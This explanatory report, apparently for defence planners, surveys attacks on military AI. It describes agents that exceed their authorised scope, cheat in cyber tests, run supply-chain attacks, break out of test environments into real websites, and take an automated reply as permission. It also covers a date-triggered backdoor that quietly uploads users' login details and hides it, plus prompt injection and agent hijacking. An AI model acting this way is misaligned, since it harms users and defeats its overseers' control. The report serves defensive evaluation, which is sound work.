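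A malicious publisher can train a model to misbehave only under a chosen condition. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents to work normally until the computer's date reached 2026. After that, the agents did the requested task but also uploaded the user's login details to the attacker. They did this on at least 99.6 per cent of requests, and in the main test their replies never mentioned it. When the same upload appeared in an unpoisoned model's record of the task, the model mentioned it in over 90 per cent of its replies. A buyer who tested such an agent in 2025 would have found nothing wrong. Testers can check for a date trigger by changing the computer's clock, but another attacker may use a different trigger, such as a place name.

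Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 training runs to see how many poisoned examples they needed to plant a backdoor. No run with fewer than 750 produced one, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agent often began to upload login details without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to detect.

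### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Microsoft has built a scanner for language models that relies on three properties of poisoned models. First, they tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and a tester can often make them repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger, by prompting them with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation. Second, the trigger makes the output unusually predictable and changes how the model weighs the parts of the prompt. Third, part of a trigger often works as well as the whole. The scanner collects the memorised fragments, tests them and ranks the likely triggers.

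According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors gave a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights and works less well when the trigger leads to varying outputs, such as insecure code. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, so the results don't show whether it would work on the ministry's drone model.

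Other methods look for traces without activating the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. In eight models built to evade the method, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although traces remained. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced phrases close to a known trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. A tester could use such phrases as a lead but would still have to find the exact wording.

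An organisation that cannot inspect a model's weights can still monitor what an agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. In their test, it caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate commands. At that rate, an agent that issued 10,000 legitimate commands a day would produce about 173 false alarms. Every malicious upload in the test used the same command, so a buyer cannot infer from the perfect score how well the monitor would detect a different one.

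### What signatures and certificates can prove

The NSA and its partners recommend recording where data came from and who changed it. People who compile a collection should attach to each item a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Anyone who downloads the item can compute the hash again and discard the item if the two don't match. People who revise the data should sign their revisions digitally. If the training database fails its certificate check, the developers should stop the training run and look for changes.

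These measures would defeat an attacker who buys an expired website and swaps its pictures. They do not help if the pictures were already poisoned when the dataset's compilers computed the hashes. The agencies also advise buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate from model providers. But the provider would certify only that the system is free from *known* compromised data, so it could honestly sign the certificate for a model with a backdoor that nobody has found.

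Later experiments cast doubt on another recommendation in the guidance, which is to add clean data until it outnumbers a small amount of poisoned data. Souly and colleagues, and later Pallakonda and colleagues, found that more clean data gave little protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. The guidance also treats an abrupt change in a model's performance as a sign of attack and a gradual one as a sign that conditions have changed, but a backdoor causes no change until someone uses the trigger.

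### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can submit inputs to a model and see its answers may be able to copy it. This takes only algebra if the model is very simple, like the vehicle detector in the earlier example, which multiplied each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and added up the results. If the detector returns that total, an attacker can set one input to 1 and the rest to 0, and the answer is that input's weight. After 1,000 such queries, one for each input, the attacker has the whole model.

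The weights of deep networks are harder to recover, so attackers usually collect the target's answers to a large number of inputs and train a substitute on them. However, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) directly recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, though not the other layers, for less than $20 in query fees.

With a copy of the model, an enemy can design camouflage or patches as if in a white-box attack, and RAND has measured how much such knowledge of a model helps an attacker. The hard part of making a copy is collecting the original model's answers. A drone does not show its confidence scores to people on the ground, so they would have to drive vehicles past it and guess from its behaviour what it had detected. A model that many users, including contractors and allies, query over a network is much more exposed.

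### Finding out what was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developers trained the model on it. For a military model, the answer could reveal that a force has photographed a particular base or recorded a particular radar. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples from their training than about new ones.

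*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular record was in a model's training data. The models were trained on 10,000 shopping records using Google's and Amazon's commercial services. The attacks were right 94 per cent of the time for Google's service and 74 per cent for Amazon's, where guessing would give 50 per cent. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that the attacks barely beat guessing on large language models in most settings, partly because such models see a huge amount of text only a few times. A model fine-tuned repeatedly on a small military collection is probably closer to the shopping-record models, and so easier to attack.

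Even an accurate attack will wrongly flag many items if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose an enemy has 1,000 satellite pictures, ten of which were in the training data, and the attack is right 94 per cent of the time both for those ten and for the rest. It will flag about nine of the ten and about 59 of the other 990, so only about one flagged picture in seven will have been in the training data.

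### Stolen files and captured equipment

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model and can study it without querying the deployed system. The thief needs a corrupt insider, a stolen password or a way into the contractor's network. The files are small enough to move easily. A model with 13 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes, and an image detector may need less than one. Weights are also hard to keep secret once many people hold them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

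An enemy who recovers a drone that runs its own model also has the model's weights, though they may be encrypted. Encryption protects them while the drone is off. To run the model, the processor must decrypt the weights, and someone who controls the drone may then be able to read them from its memory.

Mobile phones offer a rough comparison, since the attacker also holds the device. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined Android apps that contain trained models and found that 41 per cent did not protect the models at all. Using fairly simple techniques, the researchers extracted models from 66 per cent of the apps that did. Military equipment can have stronger safeguards, such as chips that erase their keys when someone opens the case. But an enemy may recover dozens of wrecks to practise on, and if every drone carries the same model, one successful extraction exposes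 the model used by the whole fleet.

### Why a model trained on classified data may itself be sensitive

A model's weights can contain pieces of its training data. Microsoft's scanner works only because language models repeat parts of what they have memorised. If developers fine-tune a language model on secret reports, a user without the right clearance might get it to repeat a sentence from them. The list of vehicles a detector recognises may also show what a force has managed to photograph, and a membership inference attack could reveal more.

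The NSA and its partners say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. In its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, DoD (2025) asks Pentagon programmes to protect the confidentiality of models as well as training data. It recommends that programmes review a system's outputs at least every time they renew its approval, in case the system now needs stricter protection. The authorising official decides whether to change the system's security category.

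A force may therefore have to choose between a better model and one it can risk losing. A detector trained on secret imagery may recognise more vehicles, but a commander may not be allowed to put it on a cheap drone that will probably crash behind enemy lines.

### How much evidence is there of attacks on military models?

There is very little public evidence that anyone has poisoned or stolen a military model. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 89 real-world attack scenarios, drawn from two public databases about AI systems of all kinds. Such a count misses attacks that victims keep quiet and backdoors whose triggers the enemy has not yet used.

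Writing aimed at defence readers tends to rely on civilian incidents and hypothetical cases. The ExecutiveGov article promotes a conference panel on data manipulation, and its military example is a hypothetical enemy who alters the appearance of vehicles in training pictures. Its closest real case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. A study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described the network as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and Atlantic Council researchers found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to it. These citations do not prove that the network changed any model's weights, because a chatbot may cite a page it has just found through a web search. The network still matters to defence because the Pentagon now offers commercial language models to its staff through its GenAI.mil platform.

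## What do security tests find in language models and AI agents?

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text. An enemy who can get the model to read a document may therefore be able to give it instructions too. In a public competition whose results came out in March 2026, participants did this to all 13 leading models they attacked. Testers have also found AI agents that go beyond their task when no enemy is involved.

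### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

Suppose an officer at a headquarters asks a language model to summarise the morning's twelve supply reports. Software joins the developer's standing instructions, the officer's request and the text of the reports into a single sequence of tokens. The model then writes its summary by predicting one token after another.

Suppose an officer asks a language model to summarise several reports, and one ends with a line asking whoever summarises it to mention that the canteen is serving soup. A clerk would know that a line in a report cannot change the officer's order, but the model has learned in training to continue a request with text that fulfils it, and it may treat this request like the officer's. If the summary mentions the soup, the prompt injection has worked, though harmlessly. The report's author only had to write the line and send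 the report, without breaking into the network or altering the model.

The US government tests language models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes prompt injection as a new form of an old problem, which arises when a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Databases had the same problem, which programmers can avoid by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

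Current language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can put markers around the reports and train the model to prioritize the officer's request, which makes injection less likely. But the model processes the markers and the reports in the same calculation, and it can follow the wrong text, just as a detector can misclassify a picture.

### Which failures need an attacker

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and blame both for mistakes that a model makes without being attacked. The table shows how four kinds of failure would look in the staff assistant.

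| Failure | Example | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The assistant follows an instruction hidden in a report | Yes, someone who can get text into what the model reads |
| Jailbreaking | A user words a request so that the model breaks its own safety rules | Yes, and the user is the attacker |
| Data leakage | The assistant quotes a restricted file to an officer without clearance | No, although an attacker can cause it |
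| Confident error | The assistant invents a delivery date and states it as fact | No |

Jailbreaking matters most when a military force does not trust the users. If only cleared officers use an AI staff assistant, the main jailbreaking risk comes from insiders. Prompt injection endangers the same assistant even if every user is loyal, because it lets an outsider attack the officer using it.

Jailbreaking has become harder, at least for some models. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a British government release, reports that testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way round the safety rules of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a general jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. A state could still easily spend several hours on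 an attack. If a military force runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on its own computers, people who control those computers can remove the safety rules altogether.

The officer may not be able to tell an injection from an error. If a summary leaves out a fuel shortage, an enemy may have planted an instruction to omit it, or the model may have missed it. The officer sees the same fluent paragraph in both cases and would have to check the original reports to find out.

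### How tools raise the stakes

An assistant that only writes summaries can do harm only through the person who reads them, while an AI agent can act before anyone reads its output. If the agent can send messages, an injected instruction may make it forward reports to an enemy. If it can change files, it may delete a record or alter a delivery order. If it can run code, it may install the attacker's program, which lets the attacker use the officer's computer as a base for an ordinary cyberattack.

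CAISI tested such tasks in a simulated office. Its staff tried to make an agent run a program from an untrusted web address, send all of a user's stored files to a stranger, and email a fraudulent link to everybody the user was due to meet. They frequently succeeded at all three.

A hijacked agent can also make an ordinary software flaw more dangerous. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a commercial product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but an attack that combined the flaws with agent hijacking worked about half the time. It could have given an attacker remote control of the computer the agent was using and let the attacker impersonate the user on other websites. Separate teams testing the model and the software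 around it might each have reported a minor problem.

### The 800 findings in military medicine

The best-known public red-team exercise on military use of language models tested medical uses. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the results in January 2025. According to its release, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. Participants compared three popular language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot.

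They produced over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, shortened this to "more than 800 vulnerabilities", which is a stronger claim. A potential vulnerability is one that a participant has flagged but nobody has yet confirmed. A bias, such as worse advice for one group of patients, can harm people without any attacker, so it may not be a vulnerability in the security sense.

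The total averages about four findings per participant. Twice as many participants would probably have found more, even though the models would have been no worse. A total also counts all findings equally, regardless of severity. If one model had 300 findings, nearly all about clumsy wording, and another had 20, each a wrong drug dose, a planner who compared totals would choose the second model, which is more dangerous.

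The planner could not estimate risk from the figure of 800 alone. They would also need to know how many times participants tried each task, how many findings describe the same fault, how often each fault recurs and how badly it could hurt a patient. For example, if a model omits an allergy from five in every 1,000 summaries, a clinic that summarises 200 notes a day can expect about one such omission daily.

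The exercise was still useful because clinicians know which omissions matter, whereas a security specialist might not notice a missing allergy. The findings also give the Pentagon material for later tests. *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* (Fox, 2025) describes plans to build reusable sets of test questions, so that testers could put the same problems to each new model. Planners would learn more from the resulting failure rates than from the original count of findings.

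### Government tests of agent hijacking

Agent hijacking is a prompt injection that makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. CAISI measured it with AgentDojo, a public test kit that researchers at ETH Zurich built. The kit simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a messaging service and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task, such as dealing with email, and encounters material containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

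The target was an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well against the kit's standard attacks. The strongest of them worked 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack worked 81 per cent of the time. It also worked in the other three settings, so an enemy might not need to know much about the system being attacked. A planner who relied on the standard attacks alone would have badly underestimated what a prepared attacker could do.

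CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, which ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but rates varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious program was highly damaging and often successful. Stealing files worked less often, but would do so much damage that CAISI advised against ignoring it.

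When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If each try had a 57 per cent chance of working in every scenario, 25 tries would almost certainly have produced at least one success in each. The attack must therefore have worked very rarely or never in some scenarios. A planner would want to know which ones, because the agent may be fairly safe in some jobs and easy to hijack in others.

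In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

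A planner needs the actual rates as well as the ratio of 12. The ratio would be the same whether the US models followed the instructions 1 per cent of the time and the DeepSeek agent 12 per cent, or the rates were 7 and 84 per cent respectively. The announcement also served a political purpose. It quoted the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that the results showed American AI "dominates".

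CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more favorable results for a Chinese model, an open-weight one from a Beijing company. The testers hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and gave the attacker four goals. For each model, they tried 31 publicly available attacks in a preliminary round and used the one that worked best in the main test. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

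CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Because this part of the test covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, CAISI said only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. New attacks had raised the success rate against Claude from 11 to 81 per cent, so a perfect score against public attacks should not reassure a planner much.

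CAISI also tested the models under different conditions. The American models had their companies' extra filters switched on, as the public would use them, while the open-weight models had no added filters, as an organisation would run them on its own computers. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between those two arrangements, but it does not separate the models' quality from the effect of the filters. A force that hosted an open-weight model with its own filters would have to test that combination.

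*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a government test of another Chinese model, measured how well the model could attack computers but not how easily an enemy could hijack an agent that uses it.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The largest published set of prompt injection results from 2026 comes from a competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used office and business tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

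In one scenario that closely resembles the staff assistant, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. A hidden instruction in a marketing message causes the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent). Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5 per cent) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5 per cent). More capable models were not reliably safer. Some attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) reports that attacks built against more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. An enemy who does not know which model a headquarters uses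 could therefore develop attacks against the most robust one available.

If each message an enemy sent had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, 200 messages would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The real chance per message could be lower, because the participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause, which an outsider would have to find out first. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They did not test attacks that unfold over several exchanges.

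The percentages also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and ask for a verdict only when they thought they had succeeded. Of the 67,634 verdicts they requested, 12.8 per cent were successes. The skill of the participants attacking each model also varied, and a few very good ones found a large share of the attacks. Small differences between models in the middle of the ranking therefore mean little.

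The competition was independent in that outsiders made the attacks without knowing which model they were attacking. But several companies whose models were tested helped sponsor it, and their employees helped write the paper, as did staff of CAISI and AISI. Most of the models date from 2025. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published about its own model, Gray Swan reran the competition several times up to August 2026.

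### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

An agent can also break its owner's rules to finish a job. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system within set limits, and AISI counts a forbidden or out-of-scope step towards the goal as cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6 per cent of tests.

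In September 2026 AISI published a more serious result from a security test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute ran the test in a simulated environment and measured how often the model attacked software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

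Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply probably did not come from a human. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

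AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no real system was at risk. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. Signs that nothing is real might lead a model to take more liberties than it would on a live network, but signs of a test might also lead it to behave better.

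OpenAI's own results seem to conflict with these. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI averaged over many everyday programming tasks, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to build a situation in which a model was likely to misbehave. Both results could be right, because an agent could behave better in most everyday work and worse in that situation. Neither test measured how often an agent misbehaves on tasks like the ones the force will set, which is what a planner needs to know.

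Several incidents in 2026 involved real systems. In July, agents broke out of an internal OpenAI security test and breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests, after a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes another case in which OpenAI models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in their test. Help Net Security reported that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

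In an incident during AISI's own testing, models took 19 out-of-scope actions across 10 of 122 runs on simulated networks. AISI tested seven models, and Scientific American reports that 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the actions were directed at real people, though AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Because the 19 actions belonged to a few connected episodes, the number of affected runs is a better measure of how often models went out of scope.

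The software developer Simon Willison thought it predictable that agents told to hack would attack real targets once the institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters. His objection limits what the incident shows about ordinary use, but it does not make the agents' behaviour acceptable, because they went beyond their defined task. Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) that AISI could not tell whether the agents knew they were dealing with the real world.

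### What this means for a military network

The rates for exceeding scope come mostly from tests in which the model's task was to attack a computer. An assistant that summarises supply reports has much less reason to break into anything, so a planner should not expect it to do so in 29 per cent of its tasks. The results are more relevant to agents that a force would use to test or defend its own networks, because that work requires the same skills and gives the agents similar reasons to exceed scope.

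Armed forces usually keep classified networks apart from the internet. An agent on such a network could not easily have reached Hugging Face or an Australian government website, but it could reach other machines on the same network, which may hold more sensitive information. Prompt injection also remains possible, because staff bring in allied reports, captured documents and copies of web pages, any of which may contain a hidden instruction. An agent that followed one could not easily send stolen files to an enemy, but it could delete files or omit a warning from a summary.

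In a later test, Britain's AISI built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Because of a setup error, the models started further inside the network than AISI intended, though without passwords.

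The error makes the test weaker evidence about an outside attacker but more relevant to a hijacked or disobedient agent, which would already be inside and would often have its user's password. However, the models had instructions to attack, so the test measured what they could do, not how often they would attack without being told to.

The simulation also differed from a defended network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Some military networks have round-the-clock monitoring, while others run old software that is hard to update, so the same agent could be far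 more dangerous on one network than on another.

The permissions a force gives an agent matter as much as the network. Astra's requests for permission would have been a useful safeguard if a person had answered them. In a busy headquarters, an officer who receives 60 requests in a shift may approve them all without reading them, or ask for a setting that approves them automatically. Testers should therefore give the staff assistant the same files, tools and approval settings it will have in use, and have real officers answer its requests.

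## Do attacks shown in the laboratory work in the field?

Attacks that fool a sensor model on a computer often lose much of their effect outdoors. How much they lose is uncertain, because researchers have seldom tested them in anything like battlefield conditions. The conclusions of two American studies appear to differ on how worried the Pentagon should be, although the researcher Andrew Lohn worked on both.

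### Pervasive weaknesses, impractical attacks

In *Hacking AI*, CSET's primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) wrote that the weaknesses of machine learning are pervasive and easy to exploit, and that "defenders appear to be losing". To demonstrate an attack, he altered a photograph of a Georgetown University building by amounts too small to notice. A common image model labelled the original a castle with 85.8 per cent confidence and the altered version a triceratops with 99.9 per cent confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

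Two years later, Zhang, Hartnett, Lohn and colleagues concluded in the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. An enemy would need to know a great deal to design such attacks, would struggle to deliver them, and could often do better with cheaper methods that don't involve AI.

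These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Lohn's primer describes a vulnerability while the RAND study estimates one part of the risk. Lohn wrote mainly about how common the weaknesses are and how easily someone can compute an attack. He had an exact copy of the image model, which he compared to having recovered a crashed spy drone, and he fed the altered file straight into it. He also wrote that how hard it is to get an attack to the victim and cause the intended harm varies from case to case. For example, a sticker might make a car's camera misread a stop sign, but the car may still stop if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic.

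Lohn thought that attackers could generally move faster than defenders, because retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack, whereas Zhang and colleagues called it "often trivial" to update a model against a specific attack that the defender has detected. Both statements can be true, since a fix for one attack pattern does not stop the next. In practice, the outcome depends on how quickly an enemy can design and deploy new patterns and how soon the defender notices each one. Zhang and colleagues accept that the defender is at a disadvantage in noticing them, because when an attack successfully hides something, nothing appears on the screen.

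### How much the attacker needs to know

The RAND researchers imagined a US force using cameras, radar and intercepted radio messages to search for a valuable enemy asset. Models sift the data, and people check what the models detect. The enemy wants the models to miss the asset.

The researchers first tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the target model. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and trucks. The classifier labelled 73 per cent of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method under five assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. An attacker who did not have the model trained a substitute, computed the attack on that, and relied on the attack also working against the target.

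| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 65 | 8 |
| The training data and the model's design | 63 | 10 |
| The training data only | 57 | 16 |
| The model's design only | 58 | 15 |
| Neither (black-box) | 55 | 18 |

Even the least informed attacker reduced the target model's accuracy to 18 per cent, only slightly better than the 10 per cent expected from random guessing among ten equally common labels. When the researchers blurred this attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, the model's accuracy rose only to 20 per cent.

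The test was easy for the attacker in other ways. The researchers altered the pixels of the digital pictures directly. They also suggested that the black-box attack worked so well because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are very alike, which makes any two models trained on them similar. An enemy that wanted to copy a detector trained on secret drone footage would have to collect and label its own footage, and the substitute might be much less like the target. Zhang and colleagues therefore urged the Pentagon to repeat the test on models it uses.

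They also advised it to protect its models' weights and training data, but acknowledged in a note that such details gave the attacker only a minor advantage in this experiment. On this evidence, the ministry should not rely on secrecy to protect its drone model, although it would make an enemy do more work.

### Patches filmed from a drone

For the outdoor experiment, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They ran the footage through three detectors, each trained on a different collection of overhead images. They had computed the patches with full knowledge of these detectors.

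Before going outdoors, the researchers tested the patches digitally and measured the results in mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors. To calculate it, a tester lists a detector's reports of one type of vehicle from most to least confident. A report counts as correct only if it has the right label and its box fits the vehicle closely enough. At each correct report, the tester works out what share of the reports so far were correct. Suppose a scene contains four tanks. The detector's first, second and fourth reports are correct, its third is a false alarm, and it misses one tank. The shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, the missed tank counts as 0, and the average over the four tanks is 0.69. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all types of vehicle, usually given as a percentage.

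The digital patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three models. But the researchers pasted them into images from the same datasets the models had trained on, so this test could not show how well the patches would work in a new place.

Outdoors, the detectors had some trouble even without patches. None had a category for Jeeps, two had not been trained on desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building. Still, they all located it in most frames. The patches caused errors when the drone flew low. In one example from 100 feet, a detector drew boxes round two separate objects instead of one Jeep. Above about 100 feet (30 metres) the patches stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns.

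Zhang and colleagues published example frames from the outdoor trial but no detection rates, so readers cannot tell how often the patches worked below that height. A successful attack also would not always help an enemy. If the detector draws two boxes around one Jeep, the mAP falls, but an analyst who saw two boxes on an otherwise empty road would still look at the video.

The 100-foot limit also does not apply generally. In the Australian experiment, Du and colleagues cut a detector's confidence with patches filmed from 60 metres, about twice that height. The effect depends on how many pixels the pattern covers in the image, which varies with the patch's size, the camera's lens and the distance. In the more recent trial by Shrestha and colleagues, every printed decal failed at scaled drone distances, which agrees better with the RAND result.

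The RAND researchers concluded from their flights that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields against aircraft watching from much farther away, and that only fixed or semi-permanent sites could use them. This conclusion is weaker than the experiment behind it. With a fixed lens, an object's width in the image shrinks in proportion to its distance. If a patch one metre wide just works at 100 feet, it would have to be four metres wide at 400 feet, about as long as the Jeep. At 250 kilometres, one of the distances the researchers had in mind, the same camera would need a patch eight kilometres wide, but the Jeep would also be too small to make out in the image. A surveillance aircraft carries a longer lens, which enlarges both the patch and the vehicle.

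An enemy's chances of hiding a vehicle with a patch depend on whether the detector can find the vehicle from fewer pixels than the patch needs to work. The Jeep trial suggests that it can, which favours the defender. The ministry's testers could check this by filming a patched vehicle with the planned camera from increasing distances, and noting where the patch stops working and where the detector stops finding the vehicle.

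### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. A patch that works on 99 per cent of frames fails on average once in every 100, which is once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. They thought that detecting the vehicle this often would be enough for clever software to follow it.

The arithmetic is right, but the 99 per cent is a supposition, not a result from their trial. They also assumed, as they state in a note, that the attack's failures in different frames are unrelated, which is unlikely. Consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart, and a vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour moves less than half a metre between them. The light, the angle and the size of the pattern barely change, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Their own flights also suggest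 that the failures are related, because the patches' effect depended heavily on the drone's altitude, and a drone may hold the same altitude for many minutes.

The table shows the effect of frames succeeding or failing together in blocks. The attack works on 99 per cent of frames overall in every row, but the block length differs.

| Frames that succeed or fail together | Average time between detections | Chance of no detection in one minute |
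|---|---|---|
| 1, as in the RAND calculation | 3.3 seconds | about 1 in 70 million |
| 30 (one second) | 100 seconds | 55 per cent |
| 300 (ten seconds) | about 17 minutes | 94 per cent |

If the patch fails only from certain angles, a lorry that crosses the camera's view in a straight line might never be detected.

Grouped failures also help the defender by making real detections easier to tell from false alarms. If the attack's failures are unrelated, nearly every detection lasts a single frame and looks like a false alarm. Software that waits for two detections in a row before reporting a vehicle would take about five and a half minutes on average to report this one. If each failure lasts a whole second, the software gets 30 detections in a row and can establish a convincing track, though it may have to wait longer for them.

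The software may also fail to use the detections it gets. Zhang and colleagues describe how a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, and nobody was attacking it. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its system changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted that she would cross its path.

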